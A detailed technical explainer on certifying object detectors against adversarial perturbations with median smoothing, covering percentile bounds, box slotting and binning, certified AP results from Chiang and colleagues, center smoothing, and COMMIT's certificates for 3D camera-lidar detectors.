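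Choosing y slightly below L avoids a small gap in *CROP*'s version of the proof, though the result still holds. *CROP* sets y equal to L and assumes the share there is exactly p̲, but the share can exceed p̲ if many outputs equal L, as they may when the outputs are whole-number game scores.

The proof does not use l or u, so *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), which bounds predictions of where pedestrians will walk, offers the median as the alternative for functions without built-in limits. *FS-IQA* (2025) describes the use of median smoothing to defend models that score image quality.

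For the car's left edge, p is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 0, so the two shares are Φ(−1.44) = 7.5% and Φ(1.44) = 92.5%. Under any perturbation shorter than 0.36, the median stays between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the outputs on the clean image.

The width of the bound in pixels depends on how much the outputs vary. If they are normally distributed with a mean of 320 and a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the limits are 320 ± 1.44 × 5, or 312.8 to 327.2. This interval is 14.4 pixels wide, compared with 544 for the mean bound on the same detector.

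A simple function reaches these limits exactly. Suppose the edge moves 20 pixels per unit of distance in one direction and does not respond to any other change. Noise of 0.25 then produces a spread of 20 × 0.25 = 5 pixels, and a perturbation of 0.36 in that direction moves the median by 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 pixels. A tighter certificate would therefore require information beyond the distribution of the noisy outputs.

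### From percentiles to ranks

The true percentiles of a detector's noisy outputs are unknown, so Chiang and colleagues estimate them from samples. They run the detector on n noisy copies of the input and sort the n values of the coordinate as K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ … ≤ Kₙ. With 2,000 values, the 150th is an estimate of the 7.5th percentile, but it is too high about half the time, so a safe lower limit has to be a value earlier in the list.

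How far down follows from counting. Each sample independently falls below the true 7.5th percentile with probability 0.075. The k-th value lies above that percentile only if fewer than k samples fall below it, so the probability of this error is the binomial sum

Σ C(n, i) · p̲ⁱ · (1 − p̲)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k − 1

The procedure takes the largest k for which the sum is at most the allowed error, which is 0.00001 at 99.999% confidence. With n = 2,000, the sum is about 0.0000074 for k = 102 and 0.0000113 for k = 103, so the lower limit is the 102nd smallest value. By symmetry, the upper limit is the 1,899th smallest.

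*CROP* gives the formula in this form. Chiang and colleagues' formula for the upper limit starts its sum at 1 and ends it one term later, which would select rank 1,898. The confidence would then be 99.9989%, so the error hardly matters in practice.

These ranks correspond to about the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the coordinate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the certified range grows from ±7.2 to about ±8.2 pixels. With only 200 copies, the ranks would be 2 and 199 and the range roughly ±12 pixels. With 100,000 copies, the range would shrink to ±7.3 pixels. The rank calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the outputs' distribution and, unlike Hoeffding's inequality for the mean, none about their range.

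The number of samples also limits the radius. If p̲ is so small that even the smallest sample is too likely to lie above the true percentile, no sample can serve as a lower bound at the required confidence. For 2,000 samples at 99.999% confidence, this happens once p̲ falls below about 0.57%, or ε/σ rises above about 2.5. With σ = 0.25, no perturbation longer than about 0.63 can be certified, however stable the detector is. *CROP* reports the same kind of limit for game-playing agents.

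### What the confidence covers

As with smoothed classifiers, the 99.999% refers to the noise drawn during certification, not to a share of perturbations. Each run of the procedure has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing noise that puts a given limit on the wrong side of its true percentile.

The limit applies to the true median, taken over all possible noise. A deployed detector can only compute the median of a finite sample, as *COMMIT* (2024) notes for its own smoothed models. The difference is small enough to include in the certificate. With 2,000 copies of the perturbed image, each with fresh noise, the sample median has a less than 1 in 100,000 chance of falling below the true 45th percentile, and the same bound holds for falling above the 55th. Applying the lemma to these two percentiles instead of the 50th widens the ideal range from ±7.2 to about ±7.8 pixels. This assumes that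 the attacker cannot predict the noise. If a detector reused the same 2,000 noise patterns for every image, an attacker could tailor the perturbation to those patterns.

Errors add up over coordinates as well as over objects. A box has four edges with two limits each, so the chance that at least one limit is wrong can reach 8 in 100,000 for one box and 96 in 100,000, or about 0.1%, for twelve. We can add the probabilities even though all the limits come from the same noisy copies, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. A test set of 5,000 images with ten boxes each would have 400,000 limits, and up to four of them could be wrong on average. That has almost no effect on an average score over the test set, but it matters to someone relying on every certificate.

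A stricter confidence level widens the range only slightly. Dividing the allowed error by 96 gives 99.999% confidence in all 96 limits of a twelve-box image at once. The ranks move from 102 and 1,899 to 93 and 1,908, and the car's range grows from about ±8.2 to ±8.4 pixels.

### Choosing the noise level

More noise makes ε/σ smaller and brings the two percentiles closer to the median. At σ = 0.5, the ratio is 0.72, and the median stays between the 24th and 76th percentiles. But the outputs usually vary more under more noise, so the range in pixels may not shrink.

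If the outputs are normally distributed, the range is ±ε times the spread divided by σ. For the function that moves 20 pixels per unit of distance, doubling the noise doubles the spread to 10 pixels, so the range is still ±7.2. More noise narrows the range only if the spread grows more slowly than σ. If the detector starts to locate the car less reliably at σ = 0.5 and the spread rises to 30 pixels, the range becomes ±21.6. More noise may also make the smoothed detector less accurate on clean images, since its output is the median of the original detector's outputs on noisy copies.

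How much noise a model tolerates varies widely between tasks. *CROP* tested agents on two Atari games. On Freeway, the certified reward of the more robust agents kept improving as σ rose, but on Pong a suitable σ for almost all agents was between 0.01 and 0.03.

One could choose σ separately for each image, but an attacker might then manipulate the choice. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) trains a network to choose σ for each image and applies median smoothing to that network too. This bounds the values of σ that any perturbation within the radius could produce, and the certificate for the classifier accounts for those bounds.

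### Could the mean do better with more information?

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, bound the mean using the variance of the noisy outputs, which is easy to estimate from the same samples. They prove that if the outputs have standard deviation s, a perturbation of length ε moves the mean by at most

s · √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1)

For the car, this is 5 × √(7.95 − 1) ≈ 13.2 pixels. A certificate based on the mean can therefore be useful, and it no longer needs l and u. But its range is nearly twice as wide as the ideal median range of ±7.2 pixels and grows much faster with the radius. At ε/σ = 2.5, the mean gives ±114 pixels and the median gives ±12.5.

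Zhang and Frank tighten their bound by also using the gradient of g, which measures how fast the mean changes with the image. For the function that moves 20 pixels per unit of distance, the gradient accounts for all the variance, and the bound drops to 7.2 pixels, the same as for the median. In a test on predicting the rotation of handwritten digits, adding the gradient raised the average certified radius from 0.090 to 0.210 and the best noise level from σ = 0.06 to σ = 0.75. They did not compare their method with median smoothing.

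Their guarantee is weaker in that it relies on confidence intervals for the variance and gradient that are exact only in the limit of many samples, whereas the binomial ranks are valid for any number of samples. When Zhang and Frank attacked 100 of the certified digit images, the predictions for two of them moved further than the certificate allowed. They attribute this to estimation error, which they expected at their 95% confidence level.

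### When the outputs spread too far

The median bound tolerates a limited number of extreme outputs. Suppose the detector confuses the car with another one in 4% of the noisy copies and puts its left edge at pixel 500, while the other outputs vary around 320 with a spread of 5. The 92.5th percentile remains in the main group, and the ideal range is about 313 to 329. The mean shifts by 7 pixels without any attack, and the standard deviation rises to about 36 pixels, so the variance bound widens to ±94.

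If the share of confused copies rises to 10%, the 92.5th percentile falls among them and the upper limit jumps to 500, although the median is still close to 320. The certificate fails because the lemma has to cover the case where the confused copies all lie in one direction. A perturbation of 0.36 in that direction could raise their share from 10% to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.10) + 1.44) = 56%. The noisy outputs alone don't show whether such a direction exists.

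Even without confused copies, small objects need very stable boxes to be certified. With 2,000 samples, the certified range is about ±1.64 times the spread. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, even a perfectly placed box around the 40-pixel-wide pedestrian can shift sideways by only about 13 pixels, so it can be certified only if the spread is below about 8 pixels. For a distant pedestrian 8 pixels wide, the spread must be below about 1.6 pixels, even though the noise changes a typical colour value by tens of levels.

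## Smoothing a whole detector: from a list of boxes to a certified list

The percentile bounds apply to a function that returns one number. To use them on a detector, someone has to turn its list of boxes into numbers that mean the same thing in every noisy copy. Chiang and colleagues do this with a wrapper around the detector, which they neither retrain nor look inside. For each image, the wrapper takes six steps:

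1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise to each.
2. Clean every copy with a denoiser, a separate network trained to remove such noise.
3. Run the detector on every copy, including its score threshold and NMS.
4. Write each list of boxes into a vector with a fixed number of entries.
5. Sort the 2,000 values of every entry, then read off the median and the two ranks that bound it.
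6. Turn the medians back into boxes, which are the smoothed detector's output, and the ranks into limits for those boxes.

The percentile lemma holds for any function of the noisy image, so the proof does not depend on how the denoiser, the network or NMS works. A swap between two boxes in NMS matters here only if it happens in enough of the noisy copies, whereas a range-based verifier must always allow for it.

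### Slots, padding and labels

The vector consists of slots with five entries each: the left, top, right and bottom edges and the class label. If a copy yields fewer boxes than there are slots, the wrapper writes ∞ into all five entries of the empty ones. A single ∞ would ruin a mean, but a median depends only on the order of the values, and ∞ simply comes last. The same ranks that bound an edge therefore also show whether a box can appear or disappear. With 2,000 copies and a radius of 0.36, the ranks are 102 and 1,899, which gives four cases:

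| Copies in which the slot holds a box | Output on the clean image | Output under perturbations within the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,899 or more | a box | always a box |
| 1,000 to 1,898 | a box | the box may disappear |
| 102 to 999 | no box | a box may appear |
| 101 or fewer | no box | never a box |

The last row gives a guarantee against false detections. If cyclists have their own slots and none of those slots contains a box in more than 101 copies, no perturbation within the radius can make the smoothed detector report a cyclist.

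The label is a number like the others, and it counts as certified only if its lower and upper limits are equal. Taking the median of labels can give odd results because the classes are numbered arbitrarily. Suppose pedestrians are class 1, cyclists 2 and cars 3, and a slot holds a pedestrian in 40% of copies, a cyclist in 20% and a car in 40%. The median label is "cyclist", the rarest of the three. Such a label can't be certified, but it still makes the clean output worse.

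### Keeping an object in the same slot

Suppose the street image contains the parked car, the pedestrian and a second car further right, with left edges at 100, 400 and 520. The wrapper fills the slots from left to right. In some copies, the detector misses the first car:

| Left edge in | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with all three boxes | 100 | 400 | 520 |
| Copies without the first car | 400 | 520 | ∞ |

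One lost detection shifts every later box by one slot. If this happens in 102 of the 2,000 copies (about 5%), the upper limits for the three left edges rise to 400, 520 and ∞. None of the objects gets a certificate, although the detector found the pedestrian and the second car every time. A false detection on the left of the image would shift all the boxes one slot the other way.

Chiang and colleagues reduce these shifts by sorting the boxes, either by confidence score or by the position of their centres, and by dividing them into bins that each have their own slots. They divide the image into a 3 × 3 grid and bin the boxes by class, by the grid cell that contains their centre, or by both.

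With class bins, losing the first car still shifts the second car but not the pedestrian. With grid bins, the three objects fall in different columns, so they cannot displace one another. In a similar illustration by Chiang and colleagues, two noisy copies contain the same three boxes in a different order. Padding alone aligns none, sorting by location aligns one, and binning before sorting aligns all three.

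However, an object near a grid line can lose its certificate. In an image 640 pixels wide, the vertical lines are at about 213 and 427, so the pedestrian's centre, at 420, is only 7 pixels from a line. If noise moves the centre with a spread of 5 pixels, it crosses the line in about 9% of copies and leaves the pedestrian's usual slot empty. The upper limits become ∞, so the pedestrian loses the certificate. If an object is centred where four cells meet, each cell holds it in about a quarter of the copies. The medians in all four cells are then ∞, and the smoothed detector misses an object that the original detector found in every copy.

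### The worst box within the limits

Once each edge has a lower and an upper limit, the next step is to find the lowest IoU with the true box that these limits allow. It is enough to check the 2⁴ = 16 boxes that have every edge at one of its two limits.

If three edges stay fixed and the fourth moves outward, the IoU rises, or stays at zero, until the moving edge reaches the matching edge of the true box, and then it falls. Its lowest value on any interval is therefore at one of the two ends. Applying this to each edge in turn shows that the worst case is one of the 16 boxes. However, if the left edge's upper limit reaches the right edge's lower limit, the box could shrink to nothing, and the worst-case IoU is zero. The same applies to the top and bottom edges.

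Suppose every box edge in the street image can move 8 pixels in either direction. For the parked car, the worst of the 16 boxes has an IoU of 0.71 with the true box, so the car passes at a threshold of 0.5. For the pedestrian, the worst box, from (392, 188) to (432, 292), has an IoU of 0.48, so the pedestrian fails.

This test is cautious because it allows all four edges to reach their worst positions at once. If perturbations could only slide the pedestrian's box sideways by 8 pixels, the worst IoU would be 0.54 and the pedestrian would pass. But the limits come from four separate calculations, so they don't show whether the edges move together.

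### Certified recall, precision and AP

A box is certifiably correct if its label is certified and correct and its worst-case IoU exceeds the threshold. Chiang and colleagues then define:

certified recall = certifiably correct boxes / ground-truth boxes

certified precision = certifiably correct boxes / largest possible number of predicted boxes

Suppose the street image has two true objects, the parked car and the pedestrian, and only the car is certifiably correct. Suppose also that an extra slot, empty on the clean image, holds a box in 6% of the noisy copies. Certified recall is 1/2. Certified precision is 1/3, because a perturbation might fill all three slots.

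The paper describes the denominator of certified precision as the number of slots that certainly hold a box. That would be a lower bound on the number of predictions, but the formula needs an upper bound, which counts every slot that is not certain to be empty. The published results suggest that the calculation used the upper bound. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of boxes counted per true object. In the best setting, at a score threshold of 0.8, certified recall was 11.44% and certified precision 29.73%, which gives 0.38. On clean images, recall was 20.87% and precision 91.93%, which gives 0.23. Any slot that is certain to hold a box also holds one on the clean image, so counting only those slots could not give more than 0.23. The 0.38 must therefore include slots that only might hold a box.

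Certified AP summarizes these two measures over several score thresholds. The threshold is part of the function being smoothed, so each new value requires a new set of percentiles. Chiang and colleagues used five values and took the area under the resulting steps, which gives a lower bound on the true area. Their best setting produced these results:

| Score threshold | Precision | Recall | Certified precision | Certified recall |
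|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 91.93% | 20.87% | 29.73% | 11.44% |
| 0.6 | 87.33% | 25.30% | 25.87% | 13.32% |
| 0.4 | 81.72% | 29.23% | 21.29% | 14.36% |
| 0.2 | 71.90% | 34.22% | 15.11% | 15.02% |
| 0.1 | 60.31% | 37.85% | 10.14% | 14.71% |

The first four certified steps add up to 0.1144 × 0.2973 + 0.0188 × 0.2587 + 0.0104 × 0.2129 + 0.0066 × 0.1511 = 0.0421. Certified recall drops slightly at the last threshold, and subtracting that step gives 0.0418. The paper reports 4.18% in one table and 4.21% in another.

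### What the experiment found in 2020

The main test used YOLOv3 on 5,000 COCO images, with noise of σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.36 and an IoU threshold of 0.5. Smoothing lowered the detector's AP on clean images from 48.66% to 32.04%, and certified AP was 4.18%. These figures use a single IoU threshold, so they are not comparable with COCO scores averaged over ten thresholds.

The choice of slots made a large difference. Each cell below gives AP on clean images, followed by certified AP:

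| Bins | Sorted by score | Sorted by location |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.60% / 1.24% | 21.51% / 1.24% |
| Class | 25.27% / 2.67% | 29.75% / 3.32% |
| 3 × 3 grid | 27.48% / 3.23% | 28.90% / 2.67% |
| Class and grid | 30.32% / 3.97% | 32.04% / 4.18% |

All eight rows use the same detector on the same images, so the gap between 17.60% and 32.04% comes entirely from how the boxes are sorted and binned. Sorting by location gave higher AP on clean images in every case, but it lowered certified AP when used with grid bins alone.

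Without bins, lowering the score threshold from 0.8 to 0.1 raised certified recall from 6.00% to 7.03% when boxes were sorted by score, but cut it from 6.80% to 3.80% when they were sorted by location. A low threshold lets in low-scoring boxes that appear and disappear as the noise changes. Sorting by score puts these at the end of the list, where they have little effect on the other boxes, while sorting by location can put them ahead of a high-scoring box and change its position in the list.

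Denoising mattered even more. Without it, the best setting fell to an AP of 9.49% and a certified AP of 0.44%, because YOLOv3 had never been trained on such noisy images. A stronger denoiser is therefore an obvious next step. Newer smoothing pipelines denoise with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. According to *Beyond Classification* (2025), the work that introduced this approach considered only classification.

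More accurate detectors did not give better certificates. Before smoothing, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify them, had slightly higher AP than YOLOv3, at 51.28% and 50.47%. After smoothing, their AP fell to 30.53% and 29.89%, and their certified AP was only 1.67% and 1.54%. Chiang and colleagues call this surprising and offer no explanation.

Chiang and colleagues compared the settings on the full set of 5,000 images. The first version of their paper used only 500, and a conference reviewer objected that sampling error could exceed the differences between sorting methods.

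### How loose is the certificate?

The certified AP of 4.18% is a lower bound, and an attacker may not be able to reduce AP that far. When Chiang and colleagues attacked their best smoothed detector with DAG (Dense Adversary Generation), which targets a detector's classification stage, recall fell by only 1.1%. By contrast, the certificates at a score threshold of 0.8 cover just 55% of the objects that the smoothed detector finds on clean images, and don't rule out losing the rest. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the bound is probably quite loose.

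The attack may also have been too weak to show much. It took 20 steps and computed each gradient from five noisy copies, which gives only a rough estimate for a median over 2,000. The experiment therefore shows only that the true worst case lies between the attack's result and the certificate's.

The certificate is probably loose, though, because it assumes that every edge of every box is shifted by its own worst-case perturbation, while a real attacker has to pick one perturbation for the whole image. It also counts every slot that might hold a box as a false detection, even if no single perturbation could fill them all.

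This second source of slack grows quickly with the radius. On 500 images, at a score threshold of 0.8, increasing the radius from 0.10 to 0.50 roughly halved certified recall, from 13.46% to 6.78%, and cut certified precision by three quarters, from 63.13% to 15.82%. The possible number of boxes rose from 1.2 to 2.4 times the number on clean images.

### Crowds and mixed boxes

Bins work less well when many similar objects stand close together. Suppose a grid cell contains ten pedestrians, and the detector misses each one independently in 1% of noisy copies. The first slot holds the right pedestrian in 99% of copies. The sixth slot does so only if the detector finds all of the first six, which happens in 0.99⁶ = 94.1% of copies. This is below the required 95%, so the sixth to tenth pedestrians will usually get no certificate, even though the detector finds each of them in 99% of copies.

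A slot that holds different objects in different copies can also produce a box that no copy contained, because the wrapper takes the median of each edge separately. Suppose three pedestrians share a slot:

| Share of copies | Left | Top | Right | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 220 | 140 | 300 |
| 30% | 180 | 150 | 280 | 450 |
| 30% | 320 | 200 | 360 | 320 |
| Median | 180 | 200 | 280 | 320 |

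The left and right edges come from the second pedestrian, and the top and bottom from the third. The resulting box has an IoU of 0.40 with the second pedestrian and does not overlap the other two, so it counts as an error. The median has the advantage over the mean that it returns a value the detector could output, but this holds only for each edge, not for the whole box. Mixing cannot happen if the same box, allowing for small movements of its edges, fills the slot in more than half of the copies. Mixing lowers AP on clean images, but the limits stay correct because they hold for each edge regardless of which object it came from.

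*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same kind of mixing in models that predict several possible futures. The method groups the noisy outputs into clusters, smooths each cluster separately and returns one of the results at random, with probability proportional to the cluster's size. In a simulation, a small drone had two routes around some obstacles. Ordinary smoothing steered it towards the middle, and it crashed in 41 of 100 flights, compared with 10 when the outputs were clustered first.

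Figueiredo and colleagues did not test the method on detectors, and it would need some changes to work on them. A detector should report all three pedestrians, not one chosen at random. They also warn that their bounds can become more conservative as the number of clusters grows, which would be a disadvantage in crowded scenes.

### Smoothing the whole output at once

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) compares whole outputs, so it doesn't need slots. It requires only a distance between any two outputs, and for boxes it uses 1 − IoU. The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. In practice, the method picks the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others, so the result is always a box that the detector returned.

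The guarantee requires that, for every perturbation within the input radius, a ball of radius R around the clean output contains more than half of the perturbed image's noisy outputs. The smallest ball containing at least half of those outputs then has a radius of at most R. Because one ball holds more than half of the outputs and the other at least half, they must share at least one. That output is at most R from each centre, so the centres are at most 2R apart. Choosing the centre from the samples only approximates the smallest ball, which raises the bound to 3R.

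Kumar and Goldstein tested this on MTCNN, a face detector, with 50 photos of celebrities. In their better setting, with noise half as large as the perturbation radius, the median guaranteed overlap with the clean output stayed above 80% for radii from 0.1 to 0.5. Guaranteeing 80% overlap means bounding the distance by 0.2, which requires R to be below 0.067. In this setting, all but about 5 of the 10,000 noisy boxes must therefore lie within 0.067 of the centre. A detector that finds one large face can be this stable, but this is much harder to achieve with the small and crowded objects in COCO.

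The 80% refers to overlap with the smoothed detector's own clean output. The box predicted under perturbation is guaranteed an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box only if the clean box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the true box. The method also needs a suitable distance between whole lists of boxes before it can cover a street scene. Comparing only the area the boxes cover would miss the earlier case of one wide box around two pedestrians.

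Few other works have certified smoothed detectors since then. *COMMIT* smooths the confidence score of a known object in systems that combine a camera with lidar. In their 2026 overview of certified detection, Lébé and colleagues name median smoothing as the only smoothing method. Newer certificates for regression do not apply directly to detectors. For example, Zhang and Frank's requires the mean and variance of an output, and neither is finite when a slot contains ∞.

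### The running cost

Smoothing 5,000 images with 2,000 copies each takes ten million runs of the detector for one score threshold, and as many runs of the denoiser. A vehicle would need 2,000 runs of each for every camera frame. At YOLO26's speeds, the detector runs alone would take between 3.4 and 24 seconds if done one after another. Lébé and colleagues consider the method hard to deploy wherever a detector has to respond quickly.

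The vehicle could use fewer copies of each frame than certification does, but its medians would then vary more. With 100 copies per frame, the ideal range for the earlier example of a car's left edge grows from ±7.8 to about ±10 pixels. Even 100 copies are too slow for a live camera if the detector processes them one after another. Liu and colleagues instead test the original detector on random perturbations, which adds no computation when the detector is in use but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Xiang and colleagues replace noise with masks that cover parts of the image, which protects against patches but not against faint changes to every pixel.

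Two methods from 2026 make smoothing much faster for classifiers. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict, from the clean image alone, how often each class would win under noise. They compare its predictions with real counts on a set of calibration images and subtract a safety margin. One run of this network replaces 10,000 runs of the classifier on noisy copies of the image, and the share of images both correctly classified and certified stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing. Including the time to prepare the network, the method becomes faster overall after roughly 50,000 to 100,000 images.

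For a detector, the second network would have to predict two percentiles for every edge in every slot, including whether they are infinite. That seems possible, but nobody has shown that the predictions would be accurate enough. The guarantee would also be weaker. The main results of Park and colleagues allow a 25% chance that the bound for an image is wrong, compared with 0.001% per limit for median smoothing. They also test stricter levels, but the guarantee at every level depends on new images resembling the calibration images, and an attacker's images need not. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier's label on an attacked image, not the fast network's.

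*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) approximates the effect of noise with a formula. The method treats most of the network as linear near the image, calculates how the noise would spread the class scores, and samples from that simple distribution. This cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds, and one small network on a Raspberry Pi ran 494 times faster.

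This approach fits detectors poorly. It needs a fixed set of class probabilities at the end of the network, and a linear function can't describe NMS, a score threshold or a box that moves to another slot. Its reliability is also doubtful for classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, Lin and colleagues tested networks trained without noise. Their formula gave 85.4% of images as correctly classified and certified, but running a network on actual noisy copies gave only 8.4%. The formula appears to describe a network far more robust to noise than the real one.

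Methods that stop sampling early would be easier to carry over to detectors. They check as they sample whether the counts so far are sufficient, and a percentile limit also comes from a count, the number of copies in which an edge lies to the left of a given pixel. But the savings are modest. In CIFAR-10 tests by Park and colleagues, two such methods still needed an average of 5,883 and 7,281 runs out of 10,000. A detector would save less, because it could stop only when the counts for every edge of every box were sufficient.

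## Certifying three-dimensional boxes from camera and lidar

A flat box in an image does not show how far away an object is. Many driving systems therefore combine a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. A detector uses both inputs to predict three-dimensional boxes. Each box has seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its width, height and length, and one for its heading, the direction it faces.

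In *COMMIT*, Huang, Chu and colleagues certify such detectors against physical changes to the scene. One perturbation set rotates the car ahead by up to 30° in either direction, and the other places it anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. Each change alters both the image and the point cloud.

### Why noise alone does not cover a turning car

Median smoothing covers every change up to a certain ℓ2 distance, but a turning car changes the input by far more than that. If 500 laser points hit the car, each 1.5 metres from its axis of rotation, a 30° turn moves each point by 0.78 metres and the whole cloud by an ℓ2 distance of √500 × 0.78 ≈ 17 metres. With noise of σ = 0.25 metres and 1,000 noisy copies, the percentile bounds can cover only about 0.6 metres. Covering 17 metres would take noise of more than 7 metres, which would scatter the car's points across the street.

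One alternative is to randomize the movement itself and run the detector on views from many random angles, as *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) describes for a moving camera. This gives tight guarantees, but sampling the views takes a lot of computation and requires a dense point cloud of the whole object.

Huang and colleagues keep the ordinary noise and divide the movement into small pieces:

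1. Cut the range of angles into 600 intervals of 0.1°, or the range of distances into 500 intervals of 1 centimetre.
2. Produce the image and the point cloud for the left end of each interval.
3. Measure how much both change between the two ends of the interval.
4. Run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the left end, and use the percentile bounds to cover the rest of the interval.
5. Keep the worst result from all the intervals.

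In the example, a turn of 0.1° moves the point cloud by only 0.06 metres, well within the range the noise covers. Certifying one scene takes 600,000 detector runs, all before deployment. If any interval fails, the certificate for the whole range fails.

### Two sensors, two kinds of noise

Colour values run from 0 to 1, while lidar coordinates are usually in metres, so a noise level that suits one sensor may ruin the other's data. The method therefore allows separate noise levels, σx for the image and σp for the points. Let Mx and Mp be the largest changes in the image and the cloud within an interval. Dividing each by its own noise level puts them on the same scale, and they then combine like the sides of a right triangle:

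ρ = √(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²)

This ρ replaces ε/σ in the percentile bounds, so the median stays between the percentiles Φ(−ρ) and Φ(ρ). If both noise levels are 0.25, the cloud moves by 0.06 metres and the image by 0.1, then ρ is about 0.46 and the limits are the 32nd and 68th percentiles. Sampling error widens them to about the 27th and 73rd.

Perturbing a second sensor as well always increases ρ, so a fusion detector must be more stable under noise than a single-sensor detector to get the same certificate. The experiments use the same value for σx and σp, so they do not show how much choosing them separately would help.

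Huang and colleagues aim for 95% confidence in each certificate and divide the allowed 5% error among the intervals. For boxes, each interval needs 14 limits, two for each of the seven numbers. The pseudocode in *COMMIT* does not divide the error among these limits, so the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 14 × 5% = 70%. Dividing by 14 as well would fix this and only slightly lower the largest ρ that 1,000 samples can certify, from about 2.35 to 2.26.

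### Between the sampled points

The detector never processes inputs at angles inside an interval, so the proof covers them by assuming that no two inputs from the same short interval differ by more than the inputs at its two ends. Huang and colleagues say this assumption is hard to prove, so they check it by experiment. In *COMMIT Certifying Robust Supplementary Material*, they compare random pairs of images from six locations and find no violation.

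The check leaves gaps. It covers images but not point clouds, and its intervals for rotation are 0.06° wide, while the certificates use 0.1°.

The assumption also looks most fragile for point clouds. Suppose a laser beam hits the car's mirror at both ends of an interval but misses it in between and hits a wall 20 metres behind. The cloud in the middle then differs from those at both ends by about 20 metres, and the certificate does not account for this. The formula also compares the clouds point by point, so it requires the same number of points at every angle. A real lidar may return fewer points when some beams hit nothing.

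### Is the car still detected?

The first certificate concerns the confidence score. The method takes the highest score among all boxes labelled "car" in each noisy copy. The percentile bound then gives a lower limit for the median of these scores. If the limit is at least 0.8 in every interval, the car counts as certifiably detected.

This is weaker than the missed-object property defined earlier, because the box with the highest score can be anywhere. A box around a parked car could satisfy the certificate while the detector misses the car ahead. The certificate also doesn't limit false detections.

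### How well does the box fit?

The second certificate bounds the IoU, now measured by volume. The same threshold is stricter in three dimensions. A box shifted by 10% of its size along each axis has an IoU of 0.68 with the original box in two dimensions but 0.57 in three.

The percentile bounds give a range for each of the seven numbers. For flat boxes, checking the 16 extreme boxes gives the exact worst case. That shortcut no longer works once a box can turn, because its edges do not line up with those of the true box. Huang and colleagues instead calculate the smallest possible intersection and the largest possible union:

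IoU ≥ h₁A₁ / (V + V_max − h₂A₂)

V is the volume of the true box, and V_max is the volume of the largest box within the ranges. The product h₁A₁, a height times a ground area, is the volume that the smallest possible box must share with the true box. The product h₂A₂ is the corresponding volume for the largest possible box. Using these two sizes is safe because enlarging a box around a fixed centre never reduces its intersection or its union with the true box.

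Two boxes with heights a and b, whose centres differ in height by d, overlap vertically by the smallest of a, b and (a + b)/2 − d, or by zero if that value is negative. The largest possible d gives the worst case.

The overlap in ground area is harder to bound because it depends on the heading. Each corner of the box lies half a diagonal from its centre, in a direction set by the heading, so the ranges for centre and heading confine each corner to a rectangle. The method computes the smallest convex shape containing all four rectangles, which also contains every possible footprint of the box. The footprint's area outside the true box is therefore at most this shape's area outside the true box. Subtracting this upper bound from the footprint's total area gives the guaranteed minimum overlap.

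This bound is safe but loose. For a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, if only the centre of its box is uncertain, by 0.2 metres either way lengthways and sideways, the convex shape measures 4.4 by 2.4 metres. Its area is 10.56 square metres, of which 2.56 lie outside the true footprint. The guaranteed overlap is 8 − 2.56 = 5.44 square metres, and the IoU bound is 5.44 / 10.56 = 0.52. In the actual worst case, the boxes share 3.8 by 1.8 metres and the IoU is 0.75. The bound is lower because it counts the overhang at both the front and the rear, although a box can stick out at only one end at a time. If only the heading is uncertain, by 5° either way, the bound is 0.64 and the actual worst case is 0.90.

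The percentile bounds treat heading as an ordinary number, so a box turned by 180° counts as far from the original even though it fills the same space. If a detector confuses front and rear in enough of the noisy copies, the range for the heading becomes so wide that the car loses its certificate, unless the software treats the two directions as equal.

### Tests in a simulator

Huang and colleagues tested five detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained them on 3,500 frames from one simulated town, adding noise to prepare them for smoothing. For certification, they placed a single car ahead of the vehicle at 15 locations in the same town, varying its colour and adding or removing buildings and pedestrians. This gave 62 scenes each for rotation and distance. The scenes overlap heavily, since four locations account for 40 of them. The images measure only 64 by 87 pixels.

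The table gives the share of scenes certified with noise of 0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for distance. "Detected" means a score of at least 0.8, and "fits" means an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Detector | Sensors | Detected, ±20° | Detected, ±30° | Fits, ±20° | Fits, ±30° | Detected, 10–15 m | Fits, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 75.8% | 0% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
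| CLOCs | both | 50.0% | 50.0% | 69.4% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | both | 51.6% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |

*COMMIT* highlights that for turns of up to 30°, it can certify confident detection in all scenes and an IoU of 0.5 in 53.2%. The first figure is for FocalsConv, which has no scenes with a certified IoU of 0.5. The second is for CLOCs, which has 33 scenes with that IoU certified and 31 with confident detection certified, so the number with both could be anywhere from 2 to 31.

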